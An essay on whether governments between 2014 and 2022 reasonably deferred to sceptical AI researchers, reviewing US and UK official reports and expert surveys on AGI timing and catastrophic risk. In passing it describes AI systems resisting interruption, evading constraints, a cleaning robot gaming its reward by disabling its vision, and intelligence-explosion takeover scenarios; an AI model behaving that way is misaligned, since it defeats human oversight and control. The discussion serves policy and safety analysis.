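# Was it reasonable for governments to defer to sceptical AI researchers before 2023?

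## What governments were told about advanced AI and what they concluded, 2014 to 2022

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. The systems of the mid-2010s were narrow, meaning that each handled one kind of task. AlphaGo, the program from the London company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, could only play Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not exist then, means AI that matches people across nearly the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly all domains.

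Some scientists and philosophers feared that advanced AI posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. The fear reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking, with three co-authors, warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Many AI researchers, the sceptics in this debate, replied that superintelligence was too distant or too unlikely to concern policymakers. Between 2014 and 2022 several governments and parliaments looked into AI and heard from both camps. Whether it was reasonable for them to defer to the sceptics depends on what they concluded from the sceptics' advice and what else they knew.

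### Judging a decision by its date

To defer to an expert is to adopt a judgement because the expert holds it, without assessing the reasons oneself. People do this constantly, and usually sensibly. Whether an official did it reasonably depends on the evidence available at the time. A family that cancels its fire insurance does not become prudent because its house is still standing a year later. Likewise, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 does not make a committee that reported in 2016 unreasonable, though hindsight bias makes it easy to think so.

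The standard also counts anything a witness told officials directly as evidence they had, whether or not the officials' report repeated it. Evidence accumulated, so a position that was reasonable in 2016 may not have been in 2021.

Officials could also defer to experts on different claims, about timing (AGI is decades away), risk (AGI is not dangerous) or policy (governments need do nothing about it now). Someone can believe that AGI is forty years off but very dangerous, and conclude that preparation should start at once because the necessary research is slow, while someone else can expect AGI soon and think it harmless. Expert agreement on timing therefore does not settle the questions of risk or policy, although several of the people quoted below moved from one claim to another within a paragraph.

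### The inquiries

The United States produced the fullest government statement. In 2016 the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops and collected 161 written responses to a request for information. A subcommittee drawn from federal agencies then wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with a covering letter dated 12 October.

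On the same day, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee had opened its inquiry after the British government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018), after hearing 57 witnesses and receiving 223 pieces of written evidence.

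The three documents differ in authority. The American council was part of the executive and could speak for the administration. The two parliamentary committees scrutinise or advise the British government, and their reports are not binding.

### The timing claim

The National Science and Technology Council reported that the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI, its term for AGI, "will not be achieved for at least decades". The council's technology committee agreed. In the covering letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broad intelligence comparable to people's within 20 years.

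*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report, gave several reasons to doubt that general AI was near. A "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow systems from general ones, and decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow methods had made little headway. Researchers at the White House's AI workshops that year saw no clear path to general AI. The field also had a history of promising too much. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

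The footnote to the sentence about consensus gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now". The year 2030 was fourteen years away, well within the covering letter's twenty. The footnote doesn't flatly contradict the other statements, since a consensus needs only most experts and "very unlikely" leaves room for a minority. But the main text gives only a minimum, "at least decades", so a minister who read it without the footnote would not have learned that any expert thought AGI might be close.

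The same authors later cited a survey in which half the researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. They called such predictions highly uncertain and cited a large review of technology forecasting, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding is an equally good reason to distrust a prediction of AGI in a given year and a confident "not for decades", but the authors did not apply it to the second claim.

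British MPs heard the disagreement in person on 24 May 2016, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned two panels in turn (*Oral evidence*, 2016). Nick Jennings, a computer scientist on the first panel and a member of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told them that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Later the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether AI might get out of control like the weapons system in *The Terminator*. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, answered that they were "an awfully long way away" from the film and, when another panellist concurred, added, "We all agree." Jennings went further, saying that no one in the room would be troubled by that in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to make the leap from existing techniques. When Stringer pressed the panel on the more distant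 future, Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, said only that the future was notoriously difficult to predict.

The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He answered the same opening question by citing surveys of people who work on AI. He said the average expert gave AI a 50 per cent chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by a date between 2040 and 2050, and thought there might be a 10 per cent chance of it within the 2020s. He granted that people who choose to work in the field may be optimists about it, but said they knew the technology better than outsiders and "we should take their judgment seriously".

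The Chair, Nicola Blackwood, repeated the 10 per cent figure in her next question, but she addressed it to the other witness on the panel, Richard Moyes of the weapons-control group Article 36. He said that general intelligence was not his area and that he had "no idea" of its future. Nobody returned to the figure during the rest of the session.

Jennings's phrase "an extremely long way away" is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of an early arrival if he meant the most likely case. His remark about lifetimes is harder to reconcile with the surveys that Cotton-Barratt described an hour or so later, since most people in a committee room in 2016 could expect to be alive in 2045. Jennings was answering a question about a rebellious weapons system, not AGI as such, but his reason concerned what machines would be able to do, and on that he was much more confident than those surveys justified.

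The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took neither side in its report. The MPs wrote that general AI had not yet been developed and that there was "continuing debate" about when it might be achieved and whether it was possible at all. They gave no date or probability, either in that passage or in their conclusions. They did not dismiss Cotton-Barratt as a witness, since they quoted him on the opacity of AlphaGo's moves, medical privacy and Britain's research strengths. So the committee did not defer to the sceptics on timing. But "continuing debate" conveyed little of what it had heard. A reader could not tell whether the debate was between fifty years and five hundred, or included a real chance of general AI within the next fourteen years.

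The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a view closer to Washington's. It announced early on that it would use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise. It said these systems had seen the recent progress and were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives, whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. For this it cited written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. The committee may have consulted others, but it offered no other support at that point for a judgement that set the scope of the whole inquiry.

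It is also a statement about the past. Whether earlier AI work counted as progress towards AGI was open to dispute, and a record of slow progress affects the odds of later progress but does not settle them. The peers treated the record as enough reason to set AGI aside, so they in effect accepted the claim about timing without giving a date.

### The risk claim

The National Science and Technology Council described the catastrophic scenario as one in which a sufficiently intelligent AI designs a more intelligent one, which designs a better one again, until machines are far more intelligent than people. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. People would then no longer be able to understand or control the machines. If the machines also controlled many critical systems, humanity would at best lose control of its future and at worst die out.

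The authors did not endorse or refute this. They doubted that explosive growth was likely "or even possible", and thought gradual improvement past the human level was also plausible. They linked the fear to science fiction and to statements by "some influential industry leaders", and said "many researchers" had a more optimistic view of machines as helpers and teammates. A reader would gather that the people who worried were not the experts.

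The submissions do not divide so neatly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, collected passages from some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI was itself a respondent, chose passages on safety and long-term outcomes, and warned that it had cut context from them. The selection is good evidence of what the White House had on file, but it does not show how opinion divided among the 161 responses.

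The professional societies were sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, wrote that "most AI researchers are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" as Bostrom had described it. The AAAI said that successes such as AlphaGo had misled the public into thinking machines already possessed general intelligence, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". It said that most experts thought superhuman and broadly intelligent systems were decades away, and that such systems might never come.

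Yet AAAI also wrote that research to make AI methods safer and more robust was "urgently needed". It wanted a funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and it asked the government to consider whether to limit the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could keep oversight. These requests were consistent with its denial that superintelligence posed a special danger, because AAAI was concerned with the ordinary dangers of AI. It held that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so AI developers could learn much from existing engineering practice.

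In the passages that MIRI published, both societies argued that nobody would build a superintelligence soon, and that perhaps nobody ever would, but neither argued that one would be harmless. Among these respondents, the US Chamber of Commerce came closest to arguing directly that AI is safe. It said that AI works within the parameters that people permit, and that fear of rogue AI rests on the mistaken idea that machines can acquire a will of their own.

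Andrew Critch of MIRI, one of the worried respondents, argued that a powerful system pursuing an objective may find ways around its constraints that look clever or creative to its designers, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. Security engineers guard against this by trying to break their own systems. Critch thought machine-learning researchers had less of this habit than they would need, because their field had advanced by building things and seeing what happened. He considered that approach unsuitable for the final development of a superintelligent machine and wanted work on a theory to begin early.

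Bostrom's submission for the Future of Humanity Institute named four problems that researchers could take up straight away:

- keeping a learning system on course when human feedback is sparse
- ensuring that a system has no incentive to resist interruption
- preventing it from taking its objective so literally that it does damage
- inferring what people want when they do not choose rationally

Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, likewise suggested public funding for work to align AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred. A respondent from Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Those who were worried therefore included AI researchers and industrial engineers as well as philosophers.

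Some of this reached the White House report, in which the National Science and Technology Council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Its first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the workshops. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that may switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The council treated such failures as an engineering matter for present systems and did not connect them with the scenario it had called dystopian, though that connection was Critch and Bostrom's main point.

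The British committees dealt with the danger more briefly. The MPs quoted, without rebuttal, a warning from Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Cotton-Barratt had also told them that making machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, that reasonable people held each view, and that one should not just assume it was easy.

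The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence went further than the others towards the sceptics. The peers wrote in their summary that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed "the real opportunities and risks" to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". This may mean that superintelligence posed no real danger at all, in which case the peers fully adopted the sceptics' claim about risk. But they may have meant only that the dangers already present were mundane, which nobody disputed, and declined to discuss the sceptics' claim.

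One piece of expert advice from these years shows how easily the timing of advanced AI was confused with its risk. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a panel of specialists every few years, issued its first report in September 2016, and the White House cited it. The panel, which was not a government body, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Because the finding covered only imminent threats, an official could accept it in full and still not know whether AGI would be dangerous when it came.

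### The policy claim

In the best-known sentence of the White House report, the National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it thought the right near-term measures were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The Council qualified this policy claim at the end of the same paragraph, where it conceded that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence and called for investment in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges.

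The recommendations give this some substance. The council wanted its AI subcommittee to monitor developments and report regularly to senior officials on milestones, the government to watch the state of AI in other countries, and industry to keep the government informed, including about "the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for:

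- one system that copes with a wide range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine cleaning in a house
- a single method that does work which previously needed several
- progress on transfer learning, where a system that has learned to translate English into Spanish picks up Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian verse, much faster

The authors saw a weakness in the plan as well. If competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, monitoring would become harder.

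The report's recommendations on research are weaker than its own argument. Recommendation 13 gives priority to "basic and long-term AI research" on the grounds that private firms underinvest in basic science, and it covers AI research of every kind. Another recommendation is for AI and safety professionals to work towards a mature field of safety engineering, but it comes with no funding. None of the 23 recommendations sets aside money for controlling systems more capable than people. Even so, MIRI, which had most reason to be disappointed, called the result "very promising".

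Obama said something similar in an interview with the magazine *Wired*, which MIRI quotes. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off, and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. If it came into view over three decades or five, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out". This was a policy of waiting for a signal rather than doing nothing. It assumed that the signal would come early enough to act on, which again relied on the claim that general AI was a long way off.

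Cotton-Barratt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write them. He said they could support research and make the rules they were already drafting robust to "possibly quite radical improvements" in AI. Blackwood asked whether it was too early for work on verifying what learning systems would do, or whether too few people were doing it. He answered that it was mostly because too few people were doing it. He said such work would be too early for most technologies, but AI could change so much that it seemed worth designing ahead.

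The MPs concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but that scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social side of AI had to begin "now", with continuing monitoring of the need for governance. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to examine "recent and potential developments" and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progression. The Future of Humanity Institute and three allied organisations had jointly proposed a body of this kind, modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s, and the innovation foundation Nesta had made a similar case. The committee recommended much the sort of body that those worried about advanced AI wanted, but left their probability estimates out of its conclusions.

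The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage". It proposed five ethical principles, which could underpin regulation later if it proved necessary, and a global summit to agree norms for the design, development and deployment of AI. These measures were for narrow AI, and the committee's summary contained no recommendations on AGI. Of the three official reports, the committee's comes closest to accepting the sceptics' position on timing, risk and policy taken together.

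In its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament acknowledged that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but its proposals mainly dealt with liability and other questions about robots that were already expected.

The British government departed most clearly from the sceptics. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT, ministers stated that they took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose aims do not match what people intend. They did not say that AGI was near, but they rejected the view that governments need not concern themselves with the danger.

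## Whether AI researchers agreed: the surveys before 2023

A consensus is agreement among most qualified experts on a stated claim. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Officials could have checked this against polls of AI researchers, which dated back to 1972, though the results depend heavily on what each poll asked.

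### The early polls, 1972 to 2013

Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence and published the results in 1973. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The most common estimate was that computers would take more than 50 years to show adult human-level intelligence. Respondents disagreed about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

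The best result for the sceptics came in 2006, at a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent said more than 50 years and 41 per cent said never. The audience included many prominent researchers, as well as graduate students and a few theoreticians. But "every other aspect" is a demanding standard, and someone who doubted that a machine could ever simulate grief might still have expected one to do most jobs.

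Enthusiasts gave earlier dates. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation. At another specialist conference in 2011, 35 respondents gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of human-level AI.

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom tried to get beyond such self-selected audiences in 2012 and 2013 by putting the same questions to four groups. They received 170 replies from 549 invitations:

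- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants in two conferences on AGI
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers among the most-cited authors were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Later surveys kept the term but changed its definition, so their dates are not strictly comparable with these.

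These 29 people are the best guide to mainstream opinion in the survey. Participants from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which pulls the overall figures towards their views, most of all on the question about harm. The AGI group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24 per cent, compared with 8 per cent among the most-cited authors and 6 per cent among the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom summarise the respondents' estimate of the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as about one in three. The most-cited authors alone put it at 21 per cent, and the chance of a good or extremely good outcome at 60 per cent.

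Officials could easily find all this. A short version of the paper appeared in 2014, and that December the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarised the survey for a general policy audience as showing that top AI scientists strongly expected HLMI this century but thought it very hard to say when. The figures Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the House of Commons committee in 2016 match the survey. The White House report quoted an even chance by 2040, which is the survey's median for all 170 replies.

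### Etzioni's poll and what it was taken to prove

In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, who are senior researchers. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and a prominent sceptic, had asked for it. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies AI forecasts, reports in *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) that 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never.

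Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, three weeks before the White House report, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He counted 92.5 per cent of the Fellows as unworried by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning of the danger, had himself taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years". Bostrom's view would also have fitted that answer, since he thought the surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Müller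 and Bostrom had asked about harm, which was the more relevant question, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad, though that threshold includes outcomes well short of catastrophe.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing. If top researchers gave HLMI only even odds by 2050, most of them would put superintelligence more than 25 years away. They noted that Etzioni could equally have said that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They asked whether governments should also ignore climate change if its worst effects were more than 25 years off.

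In his reply of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow's personal slight against Bostrom. He said that all three of them wanted to judge claims about AI risk by data and that his article had supplied some, but he did not explain how data about dates could show what the Fellows thought about danger. He was less dismissive in another interview that year than in his headline. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes him as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, though he disputed that the matter was urgent.

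His poll is strong evidence of a consensus on timing, since very few Fellows' best guess was that superintelligence would arrive within 25 years. It also shows that a quarter thought superintelligence would never arrive, and so could hardly be a threat. The other 75 per cent believed it was coming, but the poll doesn't show whether that worried them.

### The larger surveys, 2016 to 2022

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report a survey, run between May and June 2016, of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied. Their definition of HLMI was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves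 gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45.

The typical respondent was optimistic about the consequences and thought catastrophe unlikely but possible. The median probabilities were 20 per cent for an extremely good long-run outcome, 25 per cent for a good one, 10 per cent for a bad one and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one (the questionnaire's example was human extinction).

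Their questions about research separate two opinions that the sceptics often treated as one. Respondents read Russell's argument that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. About 70 per cent said this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many evidently thought the danger was real but too remote to work on yet.

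When asked separately how much priority society should give to AI safety research, 48 per cent of respondents wanted more and 12 per cent wanted less. A respondent could want more without caring about superintelligence, because the questionnaire's broad definition of safety research included making present systems easier to interpret and proving that software behaves as intended.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the exercise in late 2019 with authors from the 2018 conferences. They wrote to 2,652 people, received 524 replies and could use 296 for their forecasts. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The aggregate forecast was a 50 per cent chance of this by 2060, and the median probability of an extremely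 bad outcome was 2 per cent. Among the 49 people whose replies could be matched to their 2016 answers, the date for a 50 per cent chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people this may be chance, but it gives no sign that researchers were growing alarmed about timing. The results came out only in June 2022, too late for most of the government reports.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text and speech, in May and June 2022. It analysed 327 replies, from about 5 per cent of the active researchers it aimed to reach. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents could agree while still thinking such a catastrophe very unlikely,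 so the result is weaker than it may look. However, some respondents objected that the comparison with nuclear war was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Respondents were also split on artificial general intelligence (AGI): 58 per cent thought it should be an important concern for NLP researchers, and 57 per cent thought that recent large models were significant steps towards it.

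The last survey before ChatGPT, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August 2022. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 conference authors and received 738 replies. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave zero and 48 per cent gave at least 10 per cent. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority had risen to 69 per cent, and the share who thought work on Russell's problem less valuable than other work had fallen from 63 to 40 per cent.

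Set side by side, the surveys that asked about both timing and harm gave these results:

| Survey and year of replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Extremely bad outcome, median | Extremely bad outcome, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | 2050 | not reported | 8% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 5% | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | 2% | not reported |
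| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2059 | 5% | 14% |

A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower estimates for a narrower event, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who are forecasters with unusually accurate records (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The results appeared in 2023, so officials could not have used them before then.

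### How a middle estimate became a minimum

The surveys mostly report median dates. If a researcher's median date for HLMI is 2050, she thinks it is as likely to arrive before 2050 as after. The White House report set a minimum instead when it said that HLMI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The two statements sound alike because 2050 was decades away, but only the second rules out an early arrival.

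A rough calculation shows how much that is. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 10 per cent by 2024 and 50 per cent by 2050. The year 2036, twenty years after the White House report, falls 12 years into that 26-year gap. If the probability rises evenly between the two dates, the chance by 2036 is

10 + 40 × (12 ÷ 26) ≈ 28 per cent.

The same method applied to the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, with 10 per cent after 9 years and 50 per cent after 45, gives

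10 + 40 × (11 ÷ 36) ≈ 22 per cent

for 2036. A minister who took "at least decades" to mean at least two would therefore have set aside a chance of between a fifth and a third. If he took it to mean "not before the median date", he would have set aside half.

Researchers' estimates need not rise in a straight line over time, but the survey also asked directly for the probability of HLMI within 20 years. The median answer was 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the survey by Grace and colleagues. On that figure, the White House covering letter gave a fair if slightly confident summary when it called broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The report's flat "will not" was still wrong, because it ruled out an outcome that the median answer gave a one-in-ten chance.

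Etzioni's poll has the same limitation. Each Fellow could choose only one period, so someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have ticked "more than 25 years", as would someone who saw no chance. The 92.5 per cent figure counts the Fellows' best guesses and doesn't measure how sure they were.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

The most serious objection is that researchers gave very different answers to two questions that should have had the same answer. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But the aggregate forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. The gap remained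 in 2022, when the forecast dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 per cent likely gave a median of 40. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30 per cent. The median probability given for full automation within 20 years was 0.01 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for HLMI.

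It isn't clear which version to believe. The questions about automation first had respondents think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. This may have reminded them how hard real work is to automate, or it may have drawn their attention to occupations that they found hard to imagine without people. A sceptic can fairly say that the later dates deserve as much weight as the earlier ones, and official reports that quoted only HLMI would have understated the case for a long wait. But the same finding undermines anyone who claimed to know that AGI was decades away, because researchers don't have firm dates if a change of wording can move them by 77 years.

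Averaging creates a similar problem. The 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 9 years is an average of all respondents' probability curves, so a minority with very early forecasts can pull it up. Respondents asked directly for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10 per cent gave a median answer of 15 years away. Among those asked about the next 10 years, the median probability was 1 per cent. The typical machine-learning researcher in 2016 therefore thought HLMI less likely in the next decade than the headline figure suggests.

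For catastrophe, too, the mean is higher than the median, because some people gave very high probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's 8 per cent is a mean, so comparing it with the later medians of 5 and 2 per cent does not show that worry had fallen. The reported means rise from 8 to 9 to 14 per cent, but the first is based on only 29 people, and one respondent changing their answer from 0 to 100 per cent would have raised it by more than three points.

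The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey and told them that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased and is a waste of time". If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the surveys overstate concern. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. Grace and colleagues left the subject out of their invitation and compared respondents with non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations and longer careers on average, but neither trait predicted a researcher's dates for HLMI. Nobody could compare the two groups' opinions about danger, because the non-respondents had not given theirs.

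In 2022, 559 people answered the question about outcomes, and 48 per cent of them, about 268 people, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad one. Even if everyone else among the 4,271 authors contacted would have answered zero, which is far-fetched, the worried group would make up about 6 per cent of the whole, and hundreds of active researchers would still have seen a serious risk. The surveys prove that a worried minority existed within the field and make it likely, though not certain, that it was large.

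It is harder to say whether the probabilities themselves mean much. In 2022 AI Impacts asked one group of respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5 per cent. A different group was asked for the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent, even though the outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes together. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, conceded that its 5 per cent might turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities or something". Officials should have read such figures as "unlikely but not negligible" and not tried to distinguish 5 per cent from 3 or 8.

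Some of the surveyors also had a stake in the result. Bostrom used his data in *Superintelligence* and told respondents so, Dafoe was one of Grace's co-authors, and Etzioni was campaigning against what he saw as alarmism. This is a reason to read the survey questions before the headlines. In Etzioni's case, the wording of the questions would have been enough to expose the mistake.

The surveys had these faults, but the alternative was to ask a few experts what their colleagues thought, and researchers were bad at judging this. Respondents to Michael and colleagues' survey guessed that 47 per cent would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 per cent did. In the 2016 survey, more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive, although the forecasts were spread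 over many decades. A witness who tells a committee "We all agree", as one told British MPs that year, may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

It also mattered where the researchers a government consulted had trained. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from the United States gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 76 years, while those with first degrees from China gave the same chance within 28. Grace and colleagues found no comparable difference by seniority or citations. An American official who consulted mainly American-trained researchers would have heard far more confidence in a long wait than the field as a whole had.

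### Where there was a consensus and where there was not

Researchers broadly agreed that human-level AI was more likely than not to be decades away. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys up to 2022, and every one with an aggregate forecast put the date after 2030. Governments that adopted this claim had good evidence for it. But researchers did not broadly agree that AGI could be ruled out any sooner, and the surveys gave the White House report no basis for presenting "at least decades" as a consensus.

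The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. This was close to the truth on one part of Bostrom's scenario, the intelligence explosion. In 2016, half of the respondents gave the argument for such an explosion no more than a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct, while 29 per cent gave it more than 60 per cent. Even in 2022, 59 per cent thought that people's fears about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Yet in the same survey the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most AI researchers evidently thought the public was worried about the wrong things, but there could still be something to worry about.

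Researchers did not agree on how serious the risk was. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so Bostrom's side could not claim that the field shared its alarm. But from Michie's poll onwards, a large share of respondents did not call the danger negligible. An official who wrote that experts had dismissed the danger was reporting the opinion of only part of the field.

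The sceptics' policy claim was the best supported part of their position, and its support was the least noticed. In 2016 a clear majority of machine-learning researchers thought that work on controlling highly advanced AI was less valuable at the time than other AI research, so a government that took their advice could reasonably have given such work low priority. It could not have used their views to justify doing nothing, because four times as many researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority as wanted it to give less. A 2017 paper included both findings, so the Lords committee could have read them before it reported in April 2018.

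## What capability trends showed by 2016, 2020 and 2022

Officials could look at what AI systems did as well as what researchers predicted, because the leading laboratories published most of their results. Those results were very different in 2016, 2020 and 2022, so deferring to sceptical researchers could be reasonable in 2016 but careless in 2022.

### 2016: better than people at a few things

Most of the progress that impressed people in 2016 came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples instead of having programmers write the rules. The clearest measure of this progress was a yearly contest in labelling photographs. According to the White House report, the best system's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, while people got about 5 per cent wrong. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 also relied on deep learning. The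 report also acknowledged that the pace of improvement had surprised AI experts.

The sceptics replied that these were narrow successes. In the submissions MIRI collected, the AAAI classed AlphaGo with Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both had solved "narrowly structured problems". The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group said that AI worked well only in specialised domains. The White House report gave a reason in a footnote: each application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could turn one narrow system into a general one.

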